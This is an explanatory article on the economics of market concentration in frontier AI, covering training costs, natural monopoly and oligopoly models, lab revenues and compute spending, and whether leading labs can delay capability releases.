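# Winner-take-all dynamics in frontier AI and whether leading labs can set the pace of deployment

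## What winner-take-all means and what it is to set the pace

Winner-take-all dynamics in frontier AI are the economic forces that could leave one company, or a very few, in control of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. If only a few companies can build such models, those companies might also be able to decide how soon new capabilities reach everyone else. This became a practical question in autumn 2026, when the heads of several of these companies said publicly that AI progress should slow down. Whether they could slow it depends partly on the market they sell in and partly on factors that market shares do not measure.

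### How a frontier model is made and sold

A leading lab is a company that trains frontier models, which it does in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the model learns at this second stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest assistant, among other things. The lab then keeps the weights on its own servers, runs the model whenever a customer sends a request, and charges by subscription or by the token (a fragment of a word). Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models,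 and the developer cannot take them back.

As of December 2026, the leading labs are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Other developers, including Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, are behind by varying amounts.

The costs of these steps are very uneven. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide them into a large cost for pretraining, a much smaller one for adapting the model to each area of use, and a low cost for each answer the finished model gives. Training is a fixed cost, which the lab pays once however many users the model has. The marginal cost is the cost of serving one more user. Suppose, in invented round numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 a year to run for each user. Over its first year it costs $110 per user if it has 10 million users, and $20 if it has 100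 million. When economists speak of returns to scale in this subject, they mostly mean this drop in cost per user. A lab with few users has to charge more than its larger rival or lose money.

Market share is one firm's part of some total, so it depends on which total is measured. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business use of AI from a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, gives Anthropic 55% of what enterprises spend on calling models from their own software, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The concentration index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares, and it runs from near 0 for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Menlo's three figures alone come to 4,067. But Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a small August survey with a different ranking. Of 162 enterprises that named a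 main platform for building AI agents, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the intergovernmental economic organisation, acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to get but still calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic".

### Winner-take-all and its neighbours

People who write about AI use "winner-take-all" loosely. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a short account of Korinek and Vipra's work, starts with the danger of a winner-take-all scenario, then describes a market that might tip towards "monopoly or oligopoly", which are rather different outcomes.

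The stricter sense comes from Frank and Cook's *Winner-Take-All Markets*. In such a market, pay depends on relative performance, and the top performer earns far more than even a close competitor. In a patent race, for example, an inventor who files a week late gets nothing, even if the work was just as good. Where a few firms share nearly all the reward, "winner-take-most" is the better term.

A natural monopoly exists where one firm can serve a whole market more cheaply than two could, as with the water pipes under a town. In the invented example above, one firm serving 100 million users spends $2 billion in the year, while two firms with 50 million each spend $3 billion between them, because each has to train its own model. The first version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), found forces of this kind at work in frontier AI. An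 oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, such as the one for large airliners that Boeing and Airbus share. Those sellers may compete fiercely or hardly at all.

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen described the superstar effect, in which a slight edge in quality turns into an enormous edge in income. It requires two conditions. Lesser talent has to be a poor substitute for greater talent, since several mediocre performances do not add up to one superb one. The performer also has to be able to serve a huge audience with little more effort than a small one. Frank's *It's a winner-take-all market* illustrates the effect with opera. Around 1900, Iowa alone had more than 1,500 opera houses, and thousands of sopranos made modest livings on stages like these. Recordings then let the best soprano reach listeners everywhere, and her discs cost no more to make than her understudy's. She came to earn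 millions, while singers almost as gifted earned little.

Frontier AI only partly fits Rosen's conditions. A model is not quite like a recording, because each extra answer uses computing power. The leading models were also fairly close substitutes when Korinek and Vipra compared them in November 2024. On a popular leaderboard, users could expect to prefer the top model's answer to the runner-up's only about 55% of the time. Spending in 2026 seems to fit Rosen's account better. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access models from dozens of labs, open-weight models handled 73% of all tokens in one week of November, yet closed models took nearly three-quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

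Rosen and Adler also disagree about whether stars have to be better than their rivals. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) argues that a star can emerge from among equals because people enjoy following the performer everyone else follows. If something similar holds for AI, a lab could have most of the customers without any technical lead. It would then lack the power to delay, which comes from the technical lead.

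### A prize for one winner, or a market with few firms

"Winner-take-all" can mean either a future prize that will go to a single winner or a market that already has few firms. The two situations may well have opposite effects on the pace of deployment.

A prize for arriving first gives every contestant a reason to hurry and to overspend. The encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* describes contestants whose costly investments cancel each other out, and suggests "positional arms control" as a remedy, with the ban on steroids in sport as an example. Having few firms in a market, by contrast, can let them slow down. The only ferry company on a lake has no rival to beat, so it can wait until next year to launch its new boat. Two ferry companies might do the same by agreement.

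The prize and the number of competitors can vary independently. Two drug companies chasing one patent are in a great hurry even though each has only one rival, while a city's hundred bakeries have no prize to chase. Ryvkin and Drugov, in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, vary the number of competitors for a top prize and find that the effect on effort depends on how luck is distributed.

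Competition and concentration can also come one after the other. According to Korinek and Vipra, the hope of monopoly profits attracted many entrants to the digital platform markets of the early 2000s, and they competed at a loss, often for years, before a shake-out left one or a few dominant. Frontier AI in 2026 seems to be in both phases at once, because a handful of firms take most of the money and are still racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries about "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Anyone who argues that concentration lets the labs slow down is relying on the small number of firms, and needs to explain why the prospect of monopoly profits will not keep them racing.

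### Four things that "pace" can mean

Capability growth is the rate at which the best models improve, whoever gets to use them. Amodei wants to slow this growth, and the labs use "pacing" to mean slowing it deliberately without stopping it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wants to slow it. In Kaplan's description of Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

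Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model in its own work, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expects the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and argues that competition may lead those companies to offer outsiders less. Little of this internal use is visible from outside. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI developers, whose legal obligations mostly take effect at release, with drug companies, which must send the American regulator their trial protocols and results before and during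 testing.

Release means making a model available outside the lab, whether to everyone or to selected users. Adoption means people and organisations using it. Labs can encourage adoption by cutting prices, but they do not decide it. The OECD points out that broad productivity gains need reorganised firms, better data and new skills, all of which may come slowly. Even so, Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on deploying AI reached $177 billion in September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier.

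These four can diverge. A lab that keeps a new model from the public while its own engineers use it to build the next one is delaying release and may be speeding up capability growth. Whether leading labs can set the pace of deployment is mainly a question about release, but delaying release means something quite different if capabilities inside the labs are advancing rapidly in the meantime.

### Who sets the date

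A developer sets the pace to the extent that its choices change when the public gets a capability. The public gets a capability when the first developer releases it, so a developer's effect on that date depends on when the others would have released it. Being in front or announcing a delay is therefore not enough by itself to set the pace.

Suppose the leader has a finished model today and a lead of L months, meaning that its nearest rival will reach the same capability in L months and release at once. If the leader waits d months to release, the public gets the capability after d or L months, whichever is sooner, so the effective delay is min(d, L).

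If a lab with a three-month lead delays release by two months, the public waits two months. If it delays by six, the public waits only three, because its rival releases in month three. For the other three months, the lab gives up customers without delaying public access any further.

The follower can bring the release date forward, here from month six to month three, but cannot delay it beyond the date the leader has chosen, however long the follower is willing to wait.

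The same reasoning shows which firms must take part in a longer delay when there are more rivals. Suppose three followers are three, five and nine months behind the leader. To keep the capability from the public for six months, the leader must wait six months, the first follower three months and the second follower one month. The third doesn't have to wait at all. A longer delay requires more firms to wait, and any one of them can end it by releasing early.

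All this assumes that rivals do not react, and they probably would. A rival that sees the leader hesitate might skip some testing to win the leader's customers, which shortens L. A rival that was counting on studying the leader's released model might instead arrive later. The effect of waiting also depends on what the leader does in the meantime. If it stops training for two months, a three-month lead becomes a one-month lead, which leaves less time to delay the next model. If it only withholds a finished model and keeps using it internally, the lead may stay the same or even grow.

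Two hard cases test the definition. In the first, one firm makes 95% of all sales, which puts the concentration index above 9,000, and an open-weight developer is three months behind. The big firm dominates by any antitrust measure, but it controls the release date for three months at most, and nobody can recall the weights once they are out. It might still slow adoption if customers stay with it out of habit, though habit seems to offer little protection, since open-weight models had a 31% share of tokens on OpenRouter at the start of December 2025.

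Suppose ten equal firms, with an index of 1,000, are all forbidden by one rule to release before a certain date. Each firm has a lead of zero, so none could delay public access alone, though any could end the shared delay by releasing early. Together they delay access for as long as the rule holds and no eleventh developer appears. The test for setting the pace therefore has to be applied to the group, or to whoever wrote and enforces the rule, which may be a government.

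So labs can have little control over the date in a concentrated market and a great deal in an unconcentrated one. Concentration affects that control indirectly. High costs may reduce the number of followers and so lengthen L, and a rule that needs three signatures is presumably easier to get than one that needs thirty.

Whether labs can set the pace is also separate from whether they should. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's worry about racing but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also observes that Amodei is calling for a slowdown while running the company that is winning.

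### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that leading labs can set the pace draws on different people, not all of whom would accept the whole of it. One lab could delay a release alone, relying on its lead, or several labs could wait together. Either approach fails if someone else releases first. If all six of the argument's premises hold, the leading labs can set the pace of deployment, and the public is better off when they do.

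1. Few firms can afford the frontier. Training is a large and growing fixed cost, and only so many firms can earn it back.
2. Their leads last. If rivals catch up within weeks, L is close to zero and so is anything a single lab can delay.
3. A lead gives its holder room to wait. The leader has to be willing to forgo the revenue, and able to survive without it.
4. A few firms can agree to wait. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want something like this, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported: agreed limits on AI's abilities, with safeguards in place before each step up.
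5. Nobody outside can undo the delay. The labs themselves seem doubtful here. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that powerful capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reasons from a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI.
6. The public gains from the time. Amodei's first essay makes this a condition: "we must make wise use of the time we gain."

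## Why the cost of training leaves room for few frontier labs

The first premise, that few firms can afford the frontier, rests on the high fixed cost of training and the low cost of copying and running the finished model. Korinek and Vipra add that one model can do many jobs, such as correcting a manuscript, planning a holiday, finding an error in a program or giving health advice. A lab that has trained a model for one of these markets has therefore already paid most of the cost of entering the others. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that one firm can make two products for less than two specialist firms would spend making them separately. A company that wanted to sell only a legal assistant would still need something close to a general model, but would have only lawyers to spread the cost over. It could rent a model from a leading lab, but that would make it the lab's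 customer rather than its rival.

### When one firm is cheapest

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can produce the quantity customers want for less than two or more separate firms would spend in total, however they divided the work. Economists call cost "subadditive" at that quantity.

If a lab pays F for training and c for each unit of use, its total cost of supplying q units is C(q) = F + cq. One lab serving everyone therefore spends (k − 1)F less than k labs sharing the same customers. This holds for any F above zero, however small, so meeting the definition of a natural monopoly shows only that one lab would be the cheapest arrangement, and not how many labs will survive.

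The result also depends on c staying constant, but c may rise if a lab grows so fast that it has to rent more expensive or less suitable data centres. Suppose these crowding costs rise with the square of output. Two labs that split the customers evenly would then together have half the crowding costs of a single lab serving everyone, and splitting the market would be cheaper if that saving exceeded the cost of training a second model.

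### Compute, data and talent

The cost of training, F, is not the same for every lab. Its largest part is compute, and Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier systems grew about threefold a year over fifteen years, even as chips got cheaper. They put the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra, a leading model of 2023, at $130 million. At the same rate of growth, a training run for a leading model in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion. A lab with that much money would still have to obtain the chips, and Korinek and Vipra expected access to compute to remain a bottleneck.

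Data has become harder to get since the first labs collected theirs. By one 2024 count, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that gather text from the web. Large technology companies hold emails, videos and posts that nobody else can train on. A newcomer can use existing models to generate synthetic training text, but that takes compute, which is also scarce.

Researchers want to work where the compute and other good researchers are, so a new lab usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Capital can also come with conditions. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI insisted that investors not fund its rivals. A newcomer therefore probably faces a higher F than a leading lab, for a model that is no better.

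### How many labs a market can pay for

Estimating how many firms a market can support from their costs requires an assumption about how they compete. In the textbook model that goes back to the economist Augustin Cournot, each of n identical firms chooses how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given. Demand is a straight line, P = a − bQ, where P is the price and Q is the total quantity sold.

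In the equilibrium, each firm earns a margin over serving cost of (a − c)/(n + 1) per unit and sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units. Multiplying the two gives its yearly profit before training costs, S/(n + 1)², where S stands for (a − c)²/b. If more customers arrive, or if they value the product more, S rises. Firms keep entering for as long as this profit covers F, so the number of viable firms satisfies

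(n + 1)² = S / F,

rounded down to a whole firm. The figures below are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Market size S | Yearly fixed cost F | S / F | Viable firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $4bn | 25 | 4 |
| $100bn | $16bn | 6.25 | 1 |
| $400bn | $16bn | 25 | 4 |

With S at $100 billion and F at $4 billion, four firms each earn the $4 billion they need. If F rises to $16 billion, two firms would each earn about $11 billion and lose money, while a single firm would earn $25 billion. If S then quadruples too, there is room for four firms again. The number of firms depends only on the ratio S/F, which must more than triple, from 25 to 81, to make room for eight firms instead of four.

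S is not revenue. If serving customers cost nothing, the four firms in the first row would together take in only $16 billion a year, and they would spend all of it training four models that do the same thing. The cost in that market is still subadditive, so it is a natural monopoly even though four firms operate in it.

How fiercely firms compete matters as much as S and F, because fiercer competition leaves room for fewer firms. If the models were identical and the labs competed on price, as in Joseph Bertrand's model, any two labs would undercut each other until the price fell to c. Neither could then recover its training costs, so a second lab that foresaw this would stay out.

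### Why a bigger market may not help

In the last row of the table, F quadruples along with S, which may not be a coincidence. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains why. A salt refiner has to buy a plant of a certain minimum size, and if the demand for salt doubles, there is room for more plants. But a soft-drink company can spend as much as it likes on advertising, and a lab can spend as much as it likes on training. Sutton called such costs endogenous, because firms choose them to make customers prefer their product. A better product earns more in a larger market, so each firm spends more as the market grows.

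In a very large market with a hundred small labs, one lab could spend ten times as much as the others, sell a plainly better model and take a large share of sales. The others would have to match it or leave. Sutton found this pattern in food and drink industries across six countries. Larger national markets tended to be less concentrated for goods such as salt and sugar, but where firms advertised heavily, concentration could stay high however large the market was.

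A simple version of Sutton's model gives a number. Customers spend a fixed total S, firms first choose quality and then quantity, and a product that is 1% better costs β% more to develop. Firms break even, and none wants to change its quality, when

2(n − 1)² / n = β.

The number of firms that survive does not depend on S, the total amount customers spend. If β is 4.5, four firms survive whether customers spend $10 billion or $10 trillion. If β is about 2.7, quality is cheaper to improve, so each firm has more reason to outspend the others, and costs rise until only three firms can afford them.

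AI fits this argument fairly well. The argument requires quality to come mainly from upfront spending, but a model can also give better answers by using more compute on each request, which is a marginal cost. It also requires customers to pay for quality. Many do, but a lot of the traffic on OpenRouter goes to cheaper models.

Korinek and Vipra reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They wrote in 2024 that the investment needed for a frontier model was rising so rapidly that the number of firms a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast". They also expected the market to grow, but could not tell whether it would grow faster than the investment needed.

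### What the labs spend and earn

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's note for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget.

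Revenue has kept up with costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that the two labs' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Revenue is only a rough proxy for S, but costs growing three- or fourfold a year and sales growing at least as fast look much more like the table's last row than its middle one. The number of labs the market can support may therefore hardly have changed, despite the market's rapid growth.

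F is also much larger than the price of one training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. At all three, the runs that produced released models took less than half of the research compute. Three firms are a small sample, but the finding makes sense, because a lab has to run many experiments to learn which large run is worth paying for. An entrant has to budget for the whole research programme, including failed experiments, unless it can learn from other people's experiments.

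Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its stock-market listing (the S-1). Most of that went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, reports Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. After paying for the compute to serve customers, the company had more than $13 billion to cover research, salaries and everything else. Its adjusted operating profit was $1.62 billion, a margin of 10%, excluding the cost of paying staff in shares. Despite some of the fastest-growing sales in history, Anthropic did little better than break even, which is about the result free entry would produce.

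OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of that went on research and development, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026) in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*. In the free-entry model, no firm would spend more on research than it earns in revenue. Investors are presumably paying for a good position in the market they expect in a few years, so the number of labs depends on expectations as well as on S.

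OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round early in 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still holds $131 billion of it, while Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at about $800 billion. Most of the $630 billion is a sunk cost, because Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the contracts by value and owes that money whether or not it uses the machines.

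Hutcheson argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that Anthropic's expansion suggests finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic, which has 11,900 business customers each paying over $100,000 a year, but a new lab has no such customers to show its lenders.

### Concentration in chips, cloud and models

If costs leave room for so few firms, the market's concentration index should be high. It is, but in layers of the industry that most people overlook. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in each layer, from models down to minerals, on one scale. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

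| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by number released (2025) | not given | about 490 | 20 |
| Frontier models, by use on OpenRouter (July 2026) | 19% | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | 86% | not given | at most 1.4 |
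| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run the models, but one firm's 86% share alone contributes 7,396 points. The memory, packaging and printing machines are all used to make these chips. Akimitsu concludes that people who worry about competition among model developers are focusing on the least concentrated part of the industry.

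That conclusion depends heavily on how one measures the models. The figure of 490 comes from counting releases. There were 164 in 2025, including 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. At most a handful of those can have been among the world's most capable models at any one time. The count also gives a developer that releases ten modest models ten times the weight of one that releases a single outstanding model. Grouping the same releases by country instead of by firm gives an index above 5,500 for the first part of 2026, since nearly all of them came from China or the United States.

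The market looks less concentrated when measured by use. On OpenRouter on July 20, 2026, the largest provider had 19% of use, no other reached 16%, and Chinese developers together had about 66%. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch between models, and a company that signs a large contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic does not appear in its data. Cheap models also attract the highest-volume work. Akimitsu warns that these shares are a snapshot of a single platform.

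The leading labs come out on top when market share is measured in dollars rather than tokens, because a long answer from a cheap model uses many tokens but brings in little money. Menlo Ventures' three shares of business spending on models gave an index of at least 4,067. You and Bye use a wider total, the whole generative AI market, which was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Anthropic reportedly had $65 billion of that and OpenAI over $40 billion. Those two shares alone add more than 1,450 points to the index, which is above Akimitsu's figure for use.

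Compute looks dispersed again. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Companies that are not training frontier models own or use the rest, though some of them could presumably start training them.

Releases and tokens are the wrong things to count for this premise, because a firm can have plenty of both without being able to train the next frontier model. AI revenue is a better measure because it pays for training, but companies with another business, such as Google and Meta, can do without it for years. The compute a firm has and is willing to use for training is probably the best guide of the four. Epoch AI names the same five developers as the frontier of compute in late 2025. That is close to the four firms in the invented example,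 but only by luck, since other numbers in the example would have given two or ten.

The five may also be taking a larger part of the total. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown three- or fourfold a year. Comparing dollars with computing power is rough, but Epoch AI also expected those two labs to grow faster than the world's supply of computing power in 2026.

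### Cheaper models, price wars and newcomers

The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, which is the most natural objection to the premise. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over all other models. Little more than a year later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. Looking back on 2025, Epoch AI judged that new frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, which makes it hard for a lab to keep its lead without improving its models.

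All this is true, but F is the cost of reaching the current frontier, which keeps moving. Rapid imitation may even leave room for fewer frontier labs, because it shortens the time in which a model can earn back its training cost. If a model costs $4 billion to train and stays competitive for two years, staying at the frontier costs $2 billion a year. If it stays competitive for only six months, the cost rises to $8 billion a year. With S at $100 billion, the number of viable firms then drops from six to two. The objection is a stronger argument against the leaders' power to delay deployment, because cheap imitation keeps many firms close behind them.

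Price competition has been fierce. OpenAI cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in the twenty months after it released GPT-4, and many observers in 2024 thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Meta gave its Llama models away. Customers benefited from having many rivals to choose from, but a lab with no margin cannot recover the cost of training its models. Many labs can survive in such a market only as long as investors cover their losses.

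Margins have since recovered, at least at Anthropic. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The improvement may not have lasted. Mowshowitz reports that revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but You's estimate of nearly $10 billion in costs would put the ratio at only about $1.70 per dollar. Some of the drop may be due to a difference in definition, because You's figure includes infrastructure.

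New labs still appear. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that the market was open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", which is a demanding condition. Other labs dropped out of the race in the same period. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in return for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of competing was a major reason these labs left.

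xAI's later history is harder to read. It now trades as SpaceXAI, and its parent company has changed its business model to rent out part of its computing capacity. Anthropic and Google, two of its rivals in models, are among the tenants, according to Epoch AI. Renting out spare machines may just be good business. It does mean, though, that the best recent example of a successful newcomer has begun to earn money by supplying labs it set out to beat.

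The most plausible future entrants are probably companies that already own the computing hardware. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's cloud computing, was developing its own competing models by 2024. A cloud company can pay for years of training out of its other profits and run it in its own data centres. Very few other firms could match the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

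## Whether a lead grows or shrinks over time

Paying for frontier training puts a lab in the leading group but does not keep it ahead of others that can also pay. The second premise is that leads last. This matters because a lab acting alone can delay public access only for the length of its lead, L.

A lab with a better model may win more customers, buy more compute and get better tools for its own research, all of which help it build the next model. Labs that are behind also have advantages, mostly because copying a result is easier than finding it. Whether a lead lasts depends on which advantages take effect faster.

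### When a gap settles and when it keeps growing

Suppose one could measure capability in units, and let G be the gap between the leader and a follower. On its own, the leader gains 12 units a year and the follower 10. The follower also learns from the leader, and the further behind it is, the more there is to learn. Each year it therefore recovers some fraction k of the gap:

change in G per year = (leader's speed − follower's speed) − kG

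If k = 0.5, imitation recovers half the gap per year, while the leader gains 2 units a year by being faster. A gap of 1 unit therefore widens, because imitation recovers only half a unit a year, and a gap of 10 units shrinks, because imitation recovers 5. The gap settles at 4 units, where imitation recovers exactly 2 units a year. The follower then also advances 12 units a year, so it stays four months behind, and the leader gets no further ahead even if it remains the better lab indefinitely.

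Now suppose that the lead feeds itself, so that the leader gains an extra aG units a year:

change in G per year = (leader's speed − follower's speed) + aG − kG

If a is smaller than k, the gap still settles, at 2/(k − a) units in this example. The market tips towards one firm when a is larger than k. Each extra unit of lead then adds more to the gap than imitation removes, so the gap grows without limit and at an increasing rate.

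| Feedback a (with k = 0.5) | Gap in the long run | Leader's speed by then | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 units | 12 units a year | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 units | 14 units a year | 7 |
| 0.4 | 20 units | 20 units a year | 12 |
| 0.6 | grows without limit | grows without limit | approaches 22 |

In the last row, the gap grows from 4 units to nearly 20 after five years, yet the lead is then only about 11 months. The follower is speeding up too, because it recovers half of an ever larger gap each year. The leader's power to delay a release depends on its lead in months, so that power could have a limit even in a market that has tipped. But this assumes that imitation keeps up with the gap. If a shortage of chips or researchers caps the number of units the follower can recover each year, the lead in months also grows without limit.

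Once a exceeds k, whether a lead grows also depends on its initial size. If a were 0.6 and the follower were the faster lab by 2 units a year, a lead of less than 20 units would still shrink, but a larger one would grow, so a lab with a big enough early lead could stay ahead of one doing better research.

### What a lead brings in

User data is the most familiar source of feedback. In a coding assistant, a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the lab can turn the rejections into training material. A lab with more users gets more of this data. The advantage seems fairly weak so far, since many other labs, including the newcomer xAI, caught up with GPT-4 even though OpenAI had millions of ChatGPT users. User data may matter more for agents that work for hours at a time, because realistic long tasks are harder to invent than realistic questions.

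Switching costs keep customers in place even when a rival's model is as good. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the relationship between a developer and a "deployer", a company that builds an application on the developer's model. The deployer has to adapt the model by testing its behaviour, connecting data and tools, and writing instructions. In the process, it learns how that model fails and what it responds to, and much of this knowledge is useless with another model.

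Their model has two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer sets a fee and chooses how open to be, meaning how much it publishes that makes adaptation easier. In the second, an entrant offers a competing model at a low fee. The deployer's experience lowers the cost of staying, but whatever the incumbent published also lowers the cost of leaving, because the deployer can reuse those public tools with the entrant's model. If both developers charge the same and are equally open in the second period, the deployer stays when

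f × E ≥ o

where E is how much people used the application in the first period, o is the incumbent's openness in that period, and f is the strength of the learning effect. (Xu and colleagues write this strength as k.)

The incumbent has three sensible strategies. In "Harvest" it charges a high fee, opens up fully and lets the deployer leave. In "Defend" it keeps the high fee but publishes less, which makes leaving harder. In "Dominate" it charges a low fee to build up use, and the resulting experience keeps the deployer from leaving even though the incumbent is fairly open. As the learning effect (f) gets stronger, a developer can become first more secretive and then more open. In one of the paper's illustrations, with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5, Harvest earns most until f reaches about 0.19, Defend from there to about 0.24, and Dominate above that.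 Openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3 at the first switch, rises gradually to 0.4, then jumps to 1.1 at the second.

A law requiring full openness can backfire. If the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer as a customer, it has no reason to keep its first fee low, and the higher fee may discourage more adaptation than the openness encourages. This problem can disappear when deployers can transfer their experience to a new model.

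Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so the learning effect f adds nothing directly to the capability gap G. It can raise a only if the incumbent uses fees from customers who stay to build better models. They also warn that a developer following Dominate has kept one deployer, which is far from dominating a market. They suggest measuring the learning effect by giving application teams different amounts of experience with one model and then timing them on new tasks.

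Revenue probably matters more, because it pays for compute. Todd calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and finds that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in the first part of 2026. But Anthropic, which had less revenue than OpenAI, had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, well above OpenAI's, according to Financial Times figures collected by Willison (2026). Anthropic's overtaking OpenAI should not have happened if revenue feedback had been strong enough to tip the market.

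A better model also doesn't reliably bring in more revenue, and a lab with the most capable model can earn most of its money from another one. The same Financial Times story reported that Anthropic was struggling to attract users to its best model while cheaper tools did well.

Ties to cloud firms can strengthen the revenue effect. A cloud firm that invests in a lab gets some of the money back as rent for its machines, so it has a reason to reserve scarce chips for that lab and offer the lab's model to existing customers. A rival with equal talent may then have to wait for hardware. But cloud firms also want to fill their data centres, and even the owner of SpaceXAI rents machines to rival labs. A full merger also has a drawback. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a developer and deployer that merge stop charging each other fees but must use their own model, even when a rival's would be cheaper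 to adapt.

### How followers catch up

A follower starts out knowing that something can be done. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, which, according to Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Other labs could then read DeepSeek's description of its method and download the model. A published method spares followers the failed experiments, which are a large part of the cost of research.

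Labs now publish less of what they learn, but staff who leave take that knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers still move between the leading labs. Even if they take no documents, they may remember which approaches failed. Nobody seems to have measured how much this contributes to k, but the labs act as if such knowledge were valuable. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated aim of withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

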